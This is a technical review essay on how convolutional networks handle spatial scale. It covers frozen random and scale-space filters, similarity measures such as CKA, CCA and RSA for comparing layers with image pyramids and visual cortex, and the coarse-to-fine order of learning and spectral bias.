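$$\sum_{k=1}^{9} a_{c,c',k}\,(r_{c',k} \star x_{c'}) = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{9} a_{c,c',k}\, r_{c',k}\Big) \star x_{c'} .$$

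A 3 × 3 kernel has nine weights, and nine random kernels are almost certainly linearly independent, so the sum in brackets can equal any 3 × 3 kernel. As long as no nonlinear function separates the two steps, the "frozen" layer can compute everything that an ordinary convolutional layer can, which makes its good performance much less surprising.

The equation also explains the two worst results. When every filter was the same box blur, the layer could only blur, and accuracy fell well below that of the random filters. Accuracy collapsed when every filter passed its input through unchanged, because the layer couldn't combine neighbouring positions.

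The large drop in accuracy when all input channels share the same nine random filters is harder to explain, because one shared set can still be combined into any 3 × 3 kernel. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the drop to overlapping frequency coverage, but each channel passes through nine random filters whether or not the set is shared. The cause may be slow learning, since a random set makes some kernel shapes much easier to build than others, and gradient descent is slow to learn the difficult ones. If all channels share one set, the same shapes are difficult in every channel.

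The ConvMixer results are more impressive. ConvMixer is a depthwise network whose maps stay the same size from layer to layer, with one 8 × 8 filter per channel. To build an arbitrary 8 × 8 kernel from random ones, the network would need copies of one signal in 64 channels, and its CIFAR-10 version has only 128. The nonlinear function between filtering and mixing is a further obstacle. Freezing the filters nevertheless reduced accuracy only slightly on both CIFAR and ImageNet. ConvMixers with frozen filters could even learn to undo a fixed scrambling of all an image's pixels, a task that seems to depend entirely on spatial filtering.

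ConvMixers don't need frequency-selective filters. *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that they perform about as well with frozen impulse filters as with learned ones. An impulse filter has a single nonzero weight, so it only shifts the feature map and passes every frequency equally. Box filters do worse, and the explanation given is that the filters have to be linearly independent.

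Filter smoothness also seems to matter little for ordinary accuracy. Learned ConvMixer filters favour low frequencies. When Cazenavette and colleagues blurred the random filters so that they also favoured low frequencies, accuracy on clean images did not fall, and accuracy under the strongest adversarial attack rose by more than a quarter.

Cazenavette and colleagues conclude that learning to mix channels is far more important than learning spatial filters. Their networks performed much worse when they froze the mixing weights and trained only the spatial filters than when they did the reverse. But the comparison is uneven, because the spatial-only network had about a seventh as many weights to learn. With 64 channels in and out, one of their ResNet layers has 36,864 mixing weights and 5,184 spatial weights.

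### Where the filtering happens

In the ConvNeXt experiments, a few blurs and derivatives were enough for high accuracy. These particular filters may not be necessary, since random filters and plain shifts also work well in other architectures. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's depthwise kernels contain about 325,000 weights, roughly 1% of the network. Freezing them leaves the other 99% trainable, and most of those weights mix channels.

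Networks with frozen spatial kernels may still use band-pass filtering. Subtracting one shifted copy of a map from another gives a difference filter, which blocks uniform areas, and a mixing layer can do this subtraction with any two shifts that receive the same signal. Training might therefore combine random filters into band-pass ones, in which case freezing the spatial kernels only moves the selectivity into the mixing weights. The frozen-filter results weaken the case for inferring function from kernel shape, because a network's spatial kernels can look like noise while the network filters by scale.

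### An experiment to separate the explanations

Using scale-space filters lowers ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's accuracy by 0.25 points. These experiments don't show whether random filters would reduce it by a similar amount or by much more, because Cazenavette and colleagues used different architectures and a different training recipe. A direct comparison would train one architecture with each of four kinds of frozen filters.

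| Frozen filters | Description | Conclusion if they match the several-width set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Independent random weights | The shape of the filters hardly matters |
| Smooth random | Random weights with the same average spectrum as learned kernels | Smoothness is enough |
| Scale-space, one width | Blurs and derivatives, all about 0.6 pixels wide | One layer does not need several scales |
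| Scale-space, several widths | The same shapes at 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 pixels | – |

All networks should start from random mixing weights, because pretrained weights would favour filters like those used in pretraining. The experimenter should assign filter types to channels at random, give all filters the same overall strength and treat the constant $b$ the same way in every condition. The reference accuracy would come from an ordinary network trained with the same recipe.

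The differences may be small. If accuracy varies between runs by about 0.06 points, as it did for Lindeberg and colleagues, a difference of 0.1 points needs around seven runs per condition to reach three standard errors. The comparison should include narrow networks, since wide ones can compensate for poor filters more easily.

ConvNeXt halves the width of its maps between stages, so it works at several scales even if all its filters have the same width. Testing ConvMixer as well would remove this effect. Even in ConvMixer, repeated blurring widens the effective filter, because $n$ Gaussian blurs of width $\sigma$ have a combined width of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If a network with single-width filters performed poorly, that would be good evidence that layers need several scales at once. If it performed well, it might still be getting its range of scales from depth.

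Accuracy also can't show whether a network has rebuilt band-pass filters in its mixing weights. In the ResNets with nine random filters per channel, the sum in brackets above gives the combined kernel for every pair of channels, so one could check by computing each combined kernel's frequency response before and after training. A clear rise in the share of band-pass kernels would mean that training creates them even when the spatial filters are fixed.

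## Comparing layers with a reference pyramid by representational similarity

Researchers can study how a network arranges information internally by comparing its activations directly with the output of a system they understand. The network's accuracy reveals little about this arrangement. For questions about scale, the obvious reference is a Laplacian or steerable pyramid. The comparison requires a score for how similar two sets of responses are, and the available scores differ in which properties of the responses they leave out.

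### Similarity measures and what they ignore

Suppose two systems process the same $n$ images. Let $X$ be a table of the first system's responses, with one row per image and one column per feature, and let $Y$ be the corresponding table for the second. A feature might be a unit in a layer or a coefficient in a pyramid. We subtract each column's mean from its entries.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two systems by the distances between images in each. For each system, it computes a dissimilarity for every pair of images, such as one minus the correlation between their rows. The score is the rank correlation between the two systems' lists of dissimilarities. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) notes that RSA works with any kind of response and uses all of a system's features at once, whereas regression can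 give more weight to the features that fit best.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares images in pairs, but uses inner products instead of distances:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{T}X\|^2}{\|X^{T}X\|\;\|Y^{T}Y\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of inner products, $XX^T$ and $YY^T$.

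Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of $X$'s features and the weighted sum of $Y$'s features that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If $p$ is the smaller number of features and the correlations are $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p$, one common summary is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 .$$

A variant called SVCCA first discards the principal components with the least variance. Linear regression is simpler and treats the two sides differently, since it measures how much of $X$ a weighted sum of $Y$'s features can predict:

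$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|X - YB\|^2}{\|X\|^2}.$$

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear mixing of the features, on either side |
| SVCCA | The same, provided it keeps the same components |
| Regression of $X$ on $Y$ | Any invertible linear mixing of $Y$; rotating $X$ or rescaling all of it |
| Linear CKA | Rotating the features or rescaling them all by one factor, on either side |
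| RSA with Euclidean distances | The same as for linear CKA |

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks because CCA ignores too many differences between representations. CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear mixing of features, and they proved that any measure with this property gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent features as images. The first stage of ResNet-50 produces 802,816 activations for an ordinary photograph, so CCA would need an enormous number of images to compare it meaningfully with another layer.

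They also tested the measures on ten copies of a small network, trained from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. This was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with the versions of CCA.

Rotating a layer's channel space does not change its score on any measure in the table, even when the rotation mixes a coarse channel with a fine one so that neither holds a single band. Researchers can therefore use these measures to test whether different layers carry different bands, but not whether different channels do.

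### A grid of layers and bands

Researchers can pass a set of photographs through both a network and a pyramid, then score how similar every layer is to every band. The scores form a grid with one row per layer and one column per band. If early layers are most like the fine bands and later layers most like the coarse ones, the high scores lie along a diagonal. If every layer carries every band equally well, the rows look alike.

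No published study seems to have used representational similarity to compare a convolutional network's layers with a reference pyramid. *On The Potential of The Fractal Geometry* (2024) similarly uses CCA to compare a network's layers with hand-designed features computed from the same images, but those features are fractal measurements rather than frequency bands.

Liu, Zhu and Liu (2024), in *Multi-scale Unified Network for Image Classification*, used CKA to compare each layer's responses to images at 224 pixels and at 32 pixels. A 32-pixel image holds nothing above 16 cycles per image, so this roughly compares whole images with their coarse bands. The early layers changed most in all the networks tested. This fits the idea that early layers carry more fine detail, but later layers could also look stable because CKA gives little weight to the detail they lost. The lost detail did matter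 for classification, since ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 19.6% on the shrunken images, even after they were enlarged back to 224 pixels.

Neighbouring levels of a pyramid overlap in frequency, so before computing a full grid of layers against levels, one should score the levels against each other to see how sharp a diagonal could be. Pooling might produce a diagonal even without training, so a second grid from an untrained copy of the network is essential.

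The signs of the pyramid coefficients also complicate the comparison. A coefficient swings between positive and negative as the image shifts, whereas a layer that has rectified and pooled its responses may record only the band's strength. A coefficient's signed value need not correlate with that strength, so CKA could be close to zero even for a layer that records it perfectly. Including the coefficients' magnitudes as a second reference solves this problem. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, used a steerable pyramid with both kinds of output, though to model the brain rather than a network.

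### Why raw scores favour coarse structure

CKA gives more weight to features that vary more. Let a representation $A$ have two uncorrelated, centred features: a coarse one whose squared values sum to 100 over all the images, and a fine one whose squared values sum to 1. The size of $A^TA$ is $\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2} \approx 100.005$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A, \text{coarse}) = \frac{100^2}{100.005 \times 100} \approx 0.99995, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(A, \text{fine}) = \frac{1^2}{100.005 \times 1} \approx 0.01 .$$

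$A$ contains both the coarse and the fine feature perfectly, so CCA or a regression from $A$ would give each a score of 1. If we rescale the two features to equal size, CKA gives each of them $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. Without rescaling, a layer that has lost the fine feature completely and keeps only the coarse one would still get a CKA score of 0.99995 against $A$.

Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, but each octave holds about the same energy. This problem still arises because a finer octave spreads its energy over more waves. If an octave's energy $E$ is spread evenly over $N$ uncorrelated waves, its table of inner products has size $E/\sqrt N$. The number of waves quadruples from one octave to the next, so each octave counts half as much as the one below it.

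The table shows the CKA between a layer that holds four octaves in full and each octave alone, under three assumptions about how a single wave's power depends on its frequency $f$.

| Power of each wave | Coarsest octave | | | Finest octave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/f^2$, as in photographs | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| $1/f$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal at all frequencies | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

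The first row describes a layer that has kept everything, even though it looks like a strong preference for coarse structure. Raw pixels would produce the same pattern. Removing the layer's two finer octaves would remove half its energy and 80 of every 85 waves, but its CKA with the original would still be 0.97.

Real networks show evidence of this imbalance. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that first-layer filters for low frequencies respond much more strongly than those for high frequencies, and attributed this to natural images having less power at high frequencies.

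Equalising the bands is difficult because the rescaling has to happen inside the layer, where the researcher doesn't know which directions carry which band. Rescaling a band of the reference pyramid has no effect, since CKA ignores the overall scale of either representation. Giving every principal component of the layer equal variance would favour the fine bands instead, as the last row of the table shows. Filtering the photographs beforehand so that their power falls as $1/f$ balances the bands in the input, but the network then receives images unlike those it trained on, and its filters may unbalance the bands again.

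Regression avoids most of these problems. Researchers fit a regression from each layer to each band on some of the images, then measure $R^2$ on the rest. A layer that holds all four octaves would score 1 on each, and one that had lost the finer two would score 0 on those and 1 on the others. The regression usually needs a penalty, which makes low-variance directions harder to read (as with any linear probe), so it is best to choose the penalty separately for each band. Raw pixels provide a useful ceiling because a pyramid's coefficients are weighted sums of pixels, so regression from pixels can predict them perfectly if there are enough images.

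### Similarity by chance

Ordinary CKA is also too high when there are many features and few images. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), it approaches 1 even for random, unrelated data as the ratio of features to images grows. For unrelated Gaussian features, the expected score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_X}{n + d_X}\cdot\frac{d_Y}{n + d_Y}},$$

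where $d = (\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$ is the effective number of dimensions and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components.

This bias would affect some bands more than others. Suppose a layer has 100 effective dimensions, a coarse band has 50 and a fine band has 30,000. With 1,000 images, the layer would score about 0.07 against the coarse band and 0.30 against the fine band by chance. With 10,000 images, the chance scores would fall to 0.007 and 0.09. The fine band's chance score would still be close to the 0.11 that a layer holding all four octaves would get for the finest octave.

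A debiased version of CKA corrects this, and its scores can range from −1 to 1. CCA has a similar bias when the number of features approaches the number of images. This is one reason *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) used debiased CKA for its batches of 64 images.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared models on up to 40 images from each ImageNet class and found that most versions of CKA, including linear CKA, stabilised by ten images per class, or 10,000 in total. A version that emphasises each image's nearest neighbours needed 30,000. A grid comparing layers with pyramid bands should also include confidence intervals, computed by resampling images. Resampling pairs of images would make the intervals too narrow, because each image appears in many pairs.

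### Criticism of CKA, and what its defenders say

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels, and one left untrained. CKA was fairly high between the networks' early layers, although the filters looked completely different. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks.

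Filters can differ greatly and still arrange images in similar ways, particularly if coarse structure dominates the responses. CKA can therefore miss differences in frequency sensitivity, which matter when comparing scale. Chowers and Weiss compared first layers with a measure designed for frequency, which shows these differences more clearly. Their measure, the energy profile, records a layer's sensitivity to each component of image patches. Networks trained from different starting weights had profiles with a correlation above 0.98, while the correlation between trained and random profiles was close to zero.

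Davari and colleagues also showed how easily the score can fall. Take two identical sets of activations and, in one of them, move a single image's activations further and further away. If that image was of average size to begin with, the CKA between the two sets approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{n-1},$$

which is 0.001 for 10,000 images and 100 effective dimensions. In a real network, the image had to move very far to have this effect. Moving a whole class needed much less, and brought CKA close to zero even though one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy.

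They then trained a network to produce chosen patterns of similarity between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Making the first and last layers similar lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.4%. Other versions produced similarity grids shaped like a carrot and a Christmas tree. A network could presumably be trained in the same way to show a diagonal when compared with a reference pyramid, without changing how it uses scale.

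CKA can still be useful for ordinary networks, since nobody trains them to produce a particular score. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on earlier work, and that some of the changes they studied may be uncommon in practice. They recommend using several similarity measures, especially when the network's training history is unknown.

Kornblith and colleagues defended CKA's sensitivity to variance. The directions with the most variance are similar in networks trained from different starting weights, and gradient descent learns along them first, so a measure that ignores how much variance each direction has discards real information. This argument is good for comparing two networks but weaker for comparing a network with a pyramid, because a fine-scale band may matter to the classifier even if it varies little.

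Ding, Denain and Steinhardt built a benchmark for similarity measures in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* after finding that popular measures disagree on basic questions, such as whether networks that differ only in their starting weights learn similar representations. According to Davari and colleagues' summary of one result, deleting a layer's low-variance components barely changes CKA, even when it makes the layer much less useful to a linear probe. The fine bands of a photograph consist largely of such components.

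Irrelevant variation can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong noise to one of two identical representations, in many more dimensions than there are inputs. If the shared signal has $k$ dimensions and there are $P$ inputs, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, or 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. A layer could therefore hold a pyramid band intact and still score poorly because it also holds a lot of other information.

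*Measuring Learned Equivariance* recommends mutual information, which ignores every reversible change, because some relabellings lower the CKA score even though they lose no information. But Kornblith and colleagues point out that in a fully invertible network, the mutual information between any two layers is the same. Such a network could scramble all its bands together and still get a perfect score against a pyramid.

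In the newest test, *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) replaces a layer's trained weights with either their starting values or new random ones, then checks how well different measures predict the network's accuracy. Linear CKA distinguishes the two replacements but predicts accuracy less well than two other measures that also use data.

### When should two networks agree?

Low similarity is surprising only if there was a reason to expect high similarity. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives such a reason for networks that solve the same task: harder tasks have fewer different solutions.

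They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map (plus a constant) turns one layer's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match up to rescaling. A ReLU puts a kink in a unit's response at zero, and an invertible linear map can't remove it. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a layer of ReLUs, their kinks must therefore coincide, which forces the units responsible to match. Let $d$ be the width of the layer and $m$ the smallest number of units whose kinks any solution to the task needs there. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the share of matching units is at least

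$$\frac{m}{d}.$$

Another of their theorems assumes only weak alignment at the last layer. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that they have no redundant units, the earlier layers are aligned too, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

The theorems compare two solutions to the same task, so they do not predict that a classifier will match a pyramid, which doesn't classify anything. They would apply only if every minimal classifier had to contain a pyramid, which nobody has shown. Ordinary networks may not be minimal either, given how many near-zero kernels Gavrikov and Keuper found in their survey. Yamins and Nayebi leave for future work how well real networks and brains meet the theorems' assumptions.

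Even networks with matching units can get low scores from RSA and CKA, because both measures give more weight to duplicated features. For example, a layer with one coarse and one fine feature of equal size has a CKA of 0.71 with each feature. Adding three more copies of the coarse feature changes the scores to 0.97 and 0.24, although the layer contains no new information. Yamins and Nayebi address this problem by separating the similarity matrix into a core that the task requires and a remainder. They propose ways to remove the remainder, after which RSA and CKA follow the same theory as linear regression.

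A 2024 study by Soni and colleagues compared how regression, RSA and CKA score many networks against brain data. The correlation was 0.73 between regression and RSA scores, 0.67 between regression and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. A ranking of networks by similarity may therefore depend considerably on the measure.

Measured similarity also depends on where in a layer one records activations. Yamins and Nayebi describe AlexNet-like networks, trained from different starting weights, whose activations are almost linearly interchangeable just before each ReLU but much less so just after it.

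The untrained copy in such a comparison should have exactly the same design as the trained network. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. They found that trained and untrained networks of one type could be more alike than trained networks of different types. The same caution applies to convolutional networks.

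### Visual cortex as a stand-in for a pyramid

Researchers compare networks with the brain far more often than with a pyramid. *An encoding framework with brain inner state for natural image identification* (2019) describes the Gabor wavelet pyramid as a long-standing standard model of how early visual cortex represents local shape. But a network whose early layers resemble V1, the first visual area, does not necessarily resemble a pyramid, even if V1 does.

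The network and the pyramid can each be similar to V1 without being similar to each other, because they may match entirely different aspects of V1. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to about 46°. If the network and the pyramid each have a CKA of 0.7 with V1, the angle between them could be anything from 0° to 90°, so their CKA with each other could be anything from 1 to 0.

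Actual RSA scores against brain scans are often much lower than 0.7. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* compares small networks with scans of three people who viewed 720 pictures. The untrained network scored 0.053 for V1. Describing each picture by a single brightness value gave 0.054, so a score this low requires hardly any visual processing.

The result in the title depends on how the channels are scaled, as the paper's revision note explains. With channels at their natural sizes, the untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the trained one. With all channels rescaled to equal variance, the trained network scored 0.011 higher. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. This is the same scaling problem as in the worked example, but in real data. The untrained network's advantage also disappeared when the pictures were 32 pixels wide, the size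 used in training, instead of 224.

Parthasarathy and colleagues compared many networks' ImageNet accuracy with how well the networks predicted the responses of neurons in macaque monkeys. Accuracy was unrelated, or slightly negatively related, to the fit for V1 and V2, the second visual area. They say that networks trained for recognition describe early vision less well than traditional hand-designed models do. So V1 may well be more like a pyramid than the networks are.

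Their alternative trains AlexNet's first two layers separately, each to give similar outputs for slightly deformed copies of an image patch. The second layer gets patches twice as wide, with larger deformations. The resulting network models V2 better, which suggests that Mallat's concern with small deformations may be relevant to early vision, though the difference in scale between the layers comes from the training task.

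A study of texture gives a more specific comparison. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, used 225 synthetic textures from 15 families, each with a phase-scrambled noise image that has the same energy at every frequency. If $r_t$ and $r_n$ are a unit's responses to textures and noise, its modulation index is

$$\frac{r_t - r_n}{r_t + r_n}.$$

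| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque cortex (V1, V2) | about 0.00 | about 0.12 |
| Trained AlexNet (layers 1, 2) | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet with random weights in both layers | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Like V1, the first layer shows no preference for texture, but neither does a layer of random filters, so this match is not evidence for or against band-pass filters. The second layer's preference depends on training. With a trained first layer and a random second one, the index was only 0.05.

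The textures that produced the strongest effects differed between the network and the brain, so Laskar and colleagues searched for a set of 103 second-layer units whose average index matched V2 across the 15 families. The error fell from 0.37 for randomly chosen units to 0.03. This drop is less impressive given that the search had only 15 averages to match and hundreds of units to choose from. But the same kind of search still left an error of 0.61 in the first layer, which makes that layer a useful control.

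The second layer's match to V2 results from learning, but it is not evidence of a pyramid. A texture and its noise image have the same average energy in each band, so a unit has to detect relationships between waves to tell them apart. The network may be combining frequency bands, positions or orientations at this stage, and the index doesn't show which bands were separate beforehand.

Studies that do find a diagonal usually compare layers with brain areas. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) used RSA on electrode recordings and found that early layers were most similar to early visual areas, and later layers to later areas. Its "frequency bands" are rhythms of brain activity, measured in cycles per second, not levels of coarse or fine image detail.

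The most direct evidence that a network can change which scales it uses without becoming more similar to cortex comes from Shao and colleagues (2026). They used RSA to compare their networks with scans of V1, V4 (an intermediate area) and the temporal-occipital area. Training on partly scrambled images had strongly shifted which frequencies these networks relied on, but most were no more similar to any of the three areas than ordinary networks were. One set of the networks trained with low frequencies left unscrambled became modestly more similar to V1 and V4, but its gains were far smaller than those of networks trained to match the scans. Combining low frequencies with the band that people use produced a frequency profile close to that of the scan-trained networks, but no gain in similarity.

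## Whether coarse structure comes first, across layers and during training

People often describe vision as "coarse to fine", meaning that it handles large-scale structure before detail. For a network, this could describe the order of its layers, the order in which it learns during training, or the steps by which a generator builds an image. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes that diffusion models settle the layout before the fine detail. These orders are independent, and an ordinary convolutional classifier may well follow opposite orders across its layers and during training.

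### Ordinary and reversed networks

An ordinary convolutional network goes from fine to coarse across its layers, as receptive fields widen and feature maps shrink. In *Top-down networks*, Lelekas, Tömen and colleagues (2020) contrast this with an account of human vision in which people first pick out the salient objects in a scene and then examine the relevant ones in detail. They built networks that likewise go from coarse to fine.

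Their reversed network receives the image at three sizes, much like three levels of a Gaussian pyramid. It processes the smallest copy first, enlarges the resulting maps, merges them with the next larger copy and repeats. In a simple example with 3 × 3 kernels, a unit's receptive field in the ordinary network is 3 pixels wide after the first convolution and 18 after the last. In the reversed network, where the blur has a width of $\sigma$ pixels, the receptive field is $12\sigma + 10$ pixels wide after the first convolution, which is already 18 for $\sigma = 2/3$. The last merge combines units whose receptive fields are 3 pixels wide with units whose receptive fields are at least 22 pixels wide.

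Most of the reversed networks were about as accurate as the originals on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10, although a reversed ResNet-32 was less accurate. The reversed and original networks were not always the same size, and one reversed CIFAR-10 network had 3.4 million weights, compared with 1.0 million in the original. Still, classifying small images doesn't seem to require either order.

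The reversed networks also coped better with uncorrelated noise. This may have little to do with the coarse-to-fine order, because blurring and shrinking an image removes much of the noise, and an ordinary network given the same three copies might do as well. Lelekas and colleagues also disturbed one of the three inputs at a time. The networks were most vulnerable to changes in the middle-sized image on the digits and clothes datasets, but on CIFAR-10 they were most vulnerable to changes in the full-size image, which the network receives last.

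### The grain of saliency maps

Wang and Farrahi (2023), in *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification*, measured coarseness layer by layer. They compared end-to-end training, which adjusts all the layers together, with cascade learning, which trains one layer at a time with a classifier on top before adding the next. For both kinds of network, they retrained a classifier on the output of each convolutional layer and computed saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the score for a class.

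They then applied granulometry, which measures the typical size of the patches in a picture. Cascade learning produced large patches in the early layers and smaller ones later, on both everyday photographs and chest X-rays, while end-to-end training produced a more even spread of sizes. The published comparison covers only the first three layers.

Does a map with large patches mean that the layer uses coarse structure? Take a linear detector with weights

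$$w(x) = e^{-x^2/2s^2}\cos(2\pi f x),$$

where the envelope width $s$ is much larger than one cycle of the wave. The gradient of its output with respect to the image is $w$ itself. Saliency maps usually show the absolute value, and smoothing that over a few cycles leaves about $\frac{2}{\pi}e^{-x^2/2s^2}$, a single broad patch. The frequency $f$ has disappeared. A detector for fine fur across a whole animal would therefore produce a coarse map, and so would a detector for the animal's overall brightness.

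Wang and Farrahi smoothed their displayed gradient maps with a Gaussian filter. They also used Grad-CAM, which adds up a layer's activation maps, weighting each by its average effect on the class score. Grad-CAM maps have the resolution of the layer, so after pooling, one active position covers several pixels of the image. This makes deeper layers look coarser. With cascade learning, deeper layers looked finer, so the loss of resolution can't explain that result, but it could hide a trend towards finer patches in the end-to-end networks.

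The maps also depend on the added classifiers. Cascade learning trains the first layer to support a classifier directly, whereas in end-to-end training it learns to provide useful input to the layers above. The measurements are decent evidence that the training method changes the size of the region that drives each layer's classifier. They don't test spatial frequency, which would require filtering the images and repeating the test at each layer.

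### Spectral bias is about a different frequency

The best-known claim about the order of learning during training is that networks learn low frequencies first. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues called this spectral bias, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) called it the F-Principle in *Frequency Principle*. For instance, when a network learns $y = \sin x + \sin 2x$, its output first approaches $\sin x$ and later picks up the higher-frequency $\sin 2x$.

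The frequency here belongs to the function that the network computes. A classifier is a function of all the pixel values, and its response frequency is how rapidly its output changes as those values change. Spatial frequency, by contrast, describes the brightness pattern within a single image. Consider two functions of a row of four pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1:

$$f = \frac{x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4}{4}, \qquad g = \sin\!\big(40\pi\,\bar{x}\big), \quad \bar{x} = \frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}{4}.$$

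The function $f$ is linear, so it varies slowly with the pixel values, but it responds only to the alternating pattern, the finest detail the row can hold. The function $g$ depends only on average brightness, the coarsest property of the row, but brightening every pixel by 0.0125 can change it from 0 to 1. A network with a spectral bias should learn $f$ long before $g$, and so learn from fine detail first.

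Xu and colleagues are explicit about the distinction, and their main test on image data never filters an image. It smooths the labels instead. If $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label, written as a vector, the slowly varying part of the labels is

$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_j y_j\, e^{-|x_i - x_j|^2/2\delta}}{\sum_j e^{-|x_i - x_j|^2/2\delta}},$$

an average over images with similar pixel values, and the remainder is the rapidly varying part. They split the network's outputs in the same way and tracked the error in each part. On CIFAR-10, for both a small convolutional network and VGG-16, the error in the slow part fell much faster over a wide range of $\delta$.

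The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Diagnosing Convolutional Neural Networks using their Spectral Response* (2018) may do so when it summarises early work as showing that networks first fit the low-frequency components of "input data". *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes the two and says that researchers have reported a low-to-high order for both. For layers, *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster* (2020) reports that the function left for the last hidden layer to fit has lower response frequencies in deeper networks. This concerns how simple the remaining task is, and a simple task could still depend on fine texture.

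In photographs, though, spatial frequency and response frequency tend to rise together. Suppose two classes differ in a single spatial frequency, whose coefficient $c$ is $a$ in one class and $-a$ in the other. A smooth function that separates them has to rise from −1 to 1 over a distance of $2a$. The function $\sin(\pi c/2a)$ does this, and its response frequency is $1/(4a)$. If the differences between classes shrink roughly as $1/f$ with spatial frequency $f$, as amplitudes in photographs do, the response frequency needed to separate classes rises in proportion to $f$. Spectral bias would then favour coarse structure, but only because fine detail is faint. Strengthening the fine detail in the training images should therefore weaken or reverse the coarse-to-fine order.

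### Which image frequencies come first

In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) tested a question close to whether networks learn coarse structure first. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and, after each epoch (one pass through the training images), computed the spectrum of the gradient of the loss with respect to the test images. The peak moved from low to high spatial frequencies within about 20 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 180. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 epochs.

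Lin and colleagues interpret the peak as the band the network is currently learning. But for a linear classifier with score $\sum_k w_k x_k$, the gradient with respect to $x_k$ is proportional to $w_k$. It measures how sensitive the network already is to each frequency rather than which weights are changing, so it would still peak at high frequencies if training stopped. The moving peak fits a coarse-to-fine order, and the formula Chowers and Weiss derived for first-layer whitening produces a similar shift, but the peak doesn't show that the network spent 180 epochs learning fine detail.

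Next, they added high-frequency energy to the images. In one dataset, the added detail came from the same filters for every class, and in another, each class had its own filters. During the first three epochs, the gradient spectrum resembled the spectrum of the training images in both cases, so early sensitivity seems to follow energy whether or not it helps identify the class. Eventually, though, class-specific detail led to much higher accuracy on images with frequencies below 12 cycles removed: 68.2%, compared with 15.5% for shared detail and 27.2% for the ordinary dataset.

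Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) explain in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* how strong frequencies can keep a network from learning weak ones. Their network has one kernel as large as the image, followed by one fully connected layer, with no nonlinear function. Its response to a frequency is the product of a kernel coefficient and a later weight, each of which grows at a rate proportional to the other. Starting from small values, both grow roughly as $e^{qt}$, where $q$ is how strongly that frequency distinguishes the classes. If one frequency is twice as strong as another, its product has grown 10,000-fold by the time the weaker one's has grown 100-fold. Once the strong frequency accounts for the labels, little error remains to make the weaker one's product grow further.

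Pinson and colleagues find that such networks learn broad distinctions between classes before narrow ones, using only the dominant frequencies for each. "Broad" refers to the classes, so if two large groups of images differed mainly in texture, the network would learn the texture first.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, whose work on frequency shortcuts came up earlier, divided the spectrum into four bands and generated four synthetic datasets, each with one class that contained only a single band. A ResNet-18 learned to recognise that class within the first few of 500 training steps, even when its band was the highest. This may not mean that the network learned fine detail first, because the other classes in the highest-band dataset all contained lower frequencies. The network could have identified the single-band class by its lack of coarse structure alone. A fairer test would give every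 class the same coarse content and vary only the fine band.

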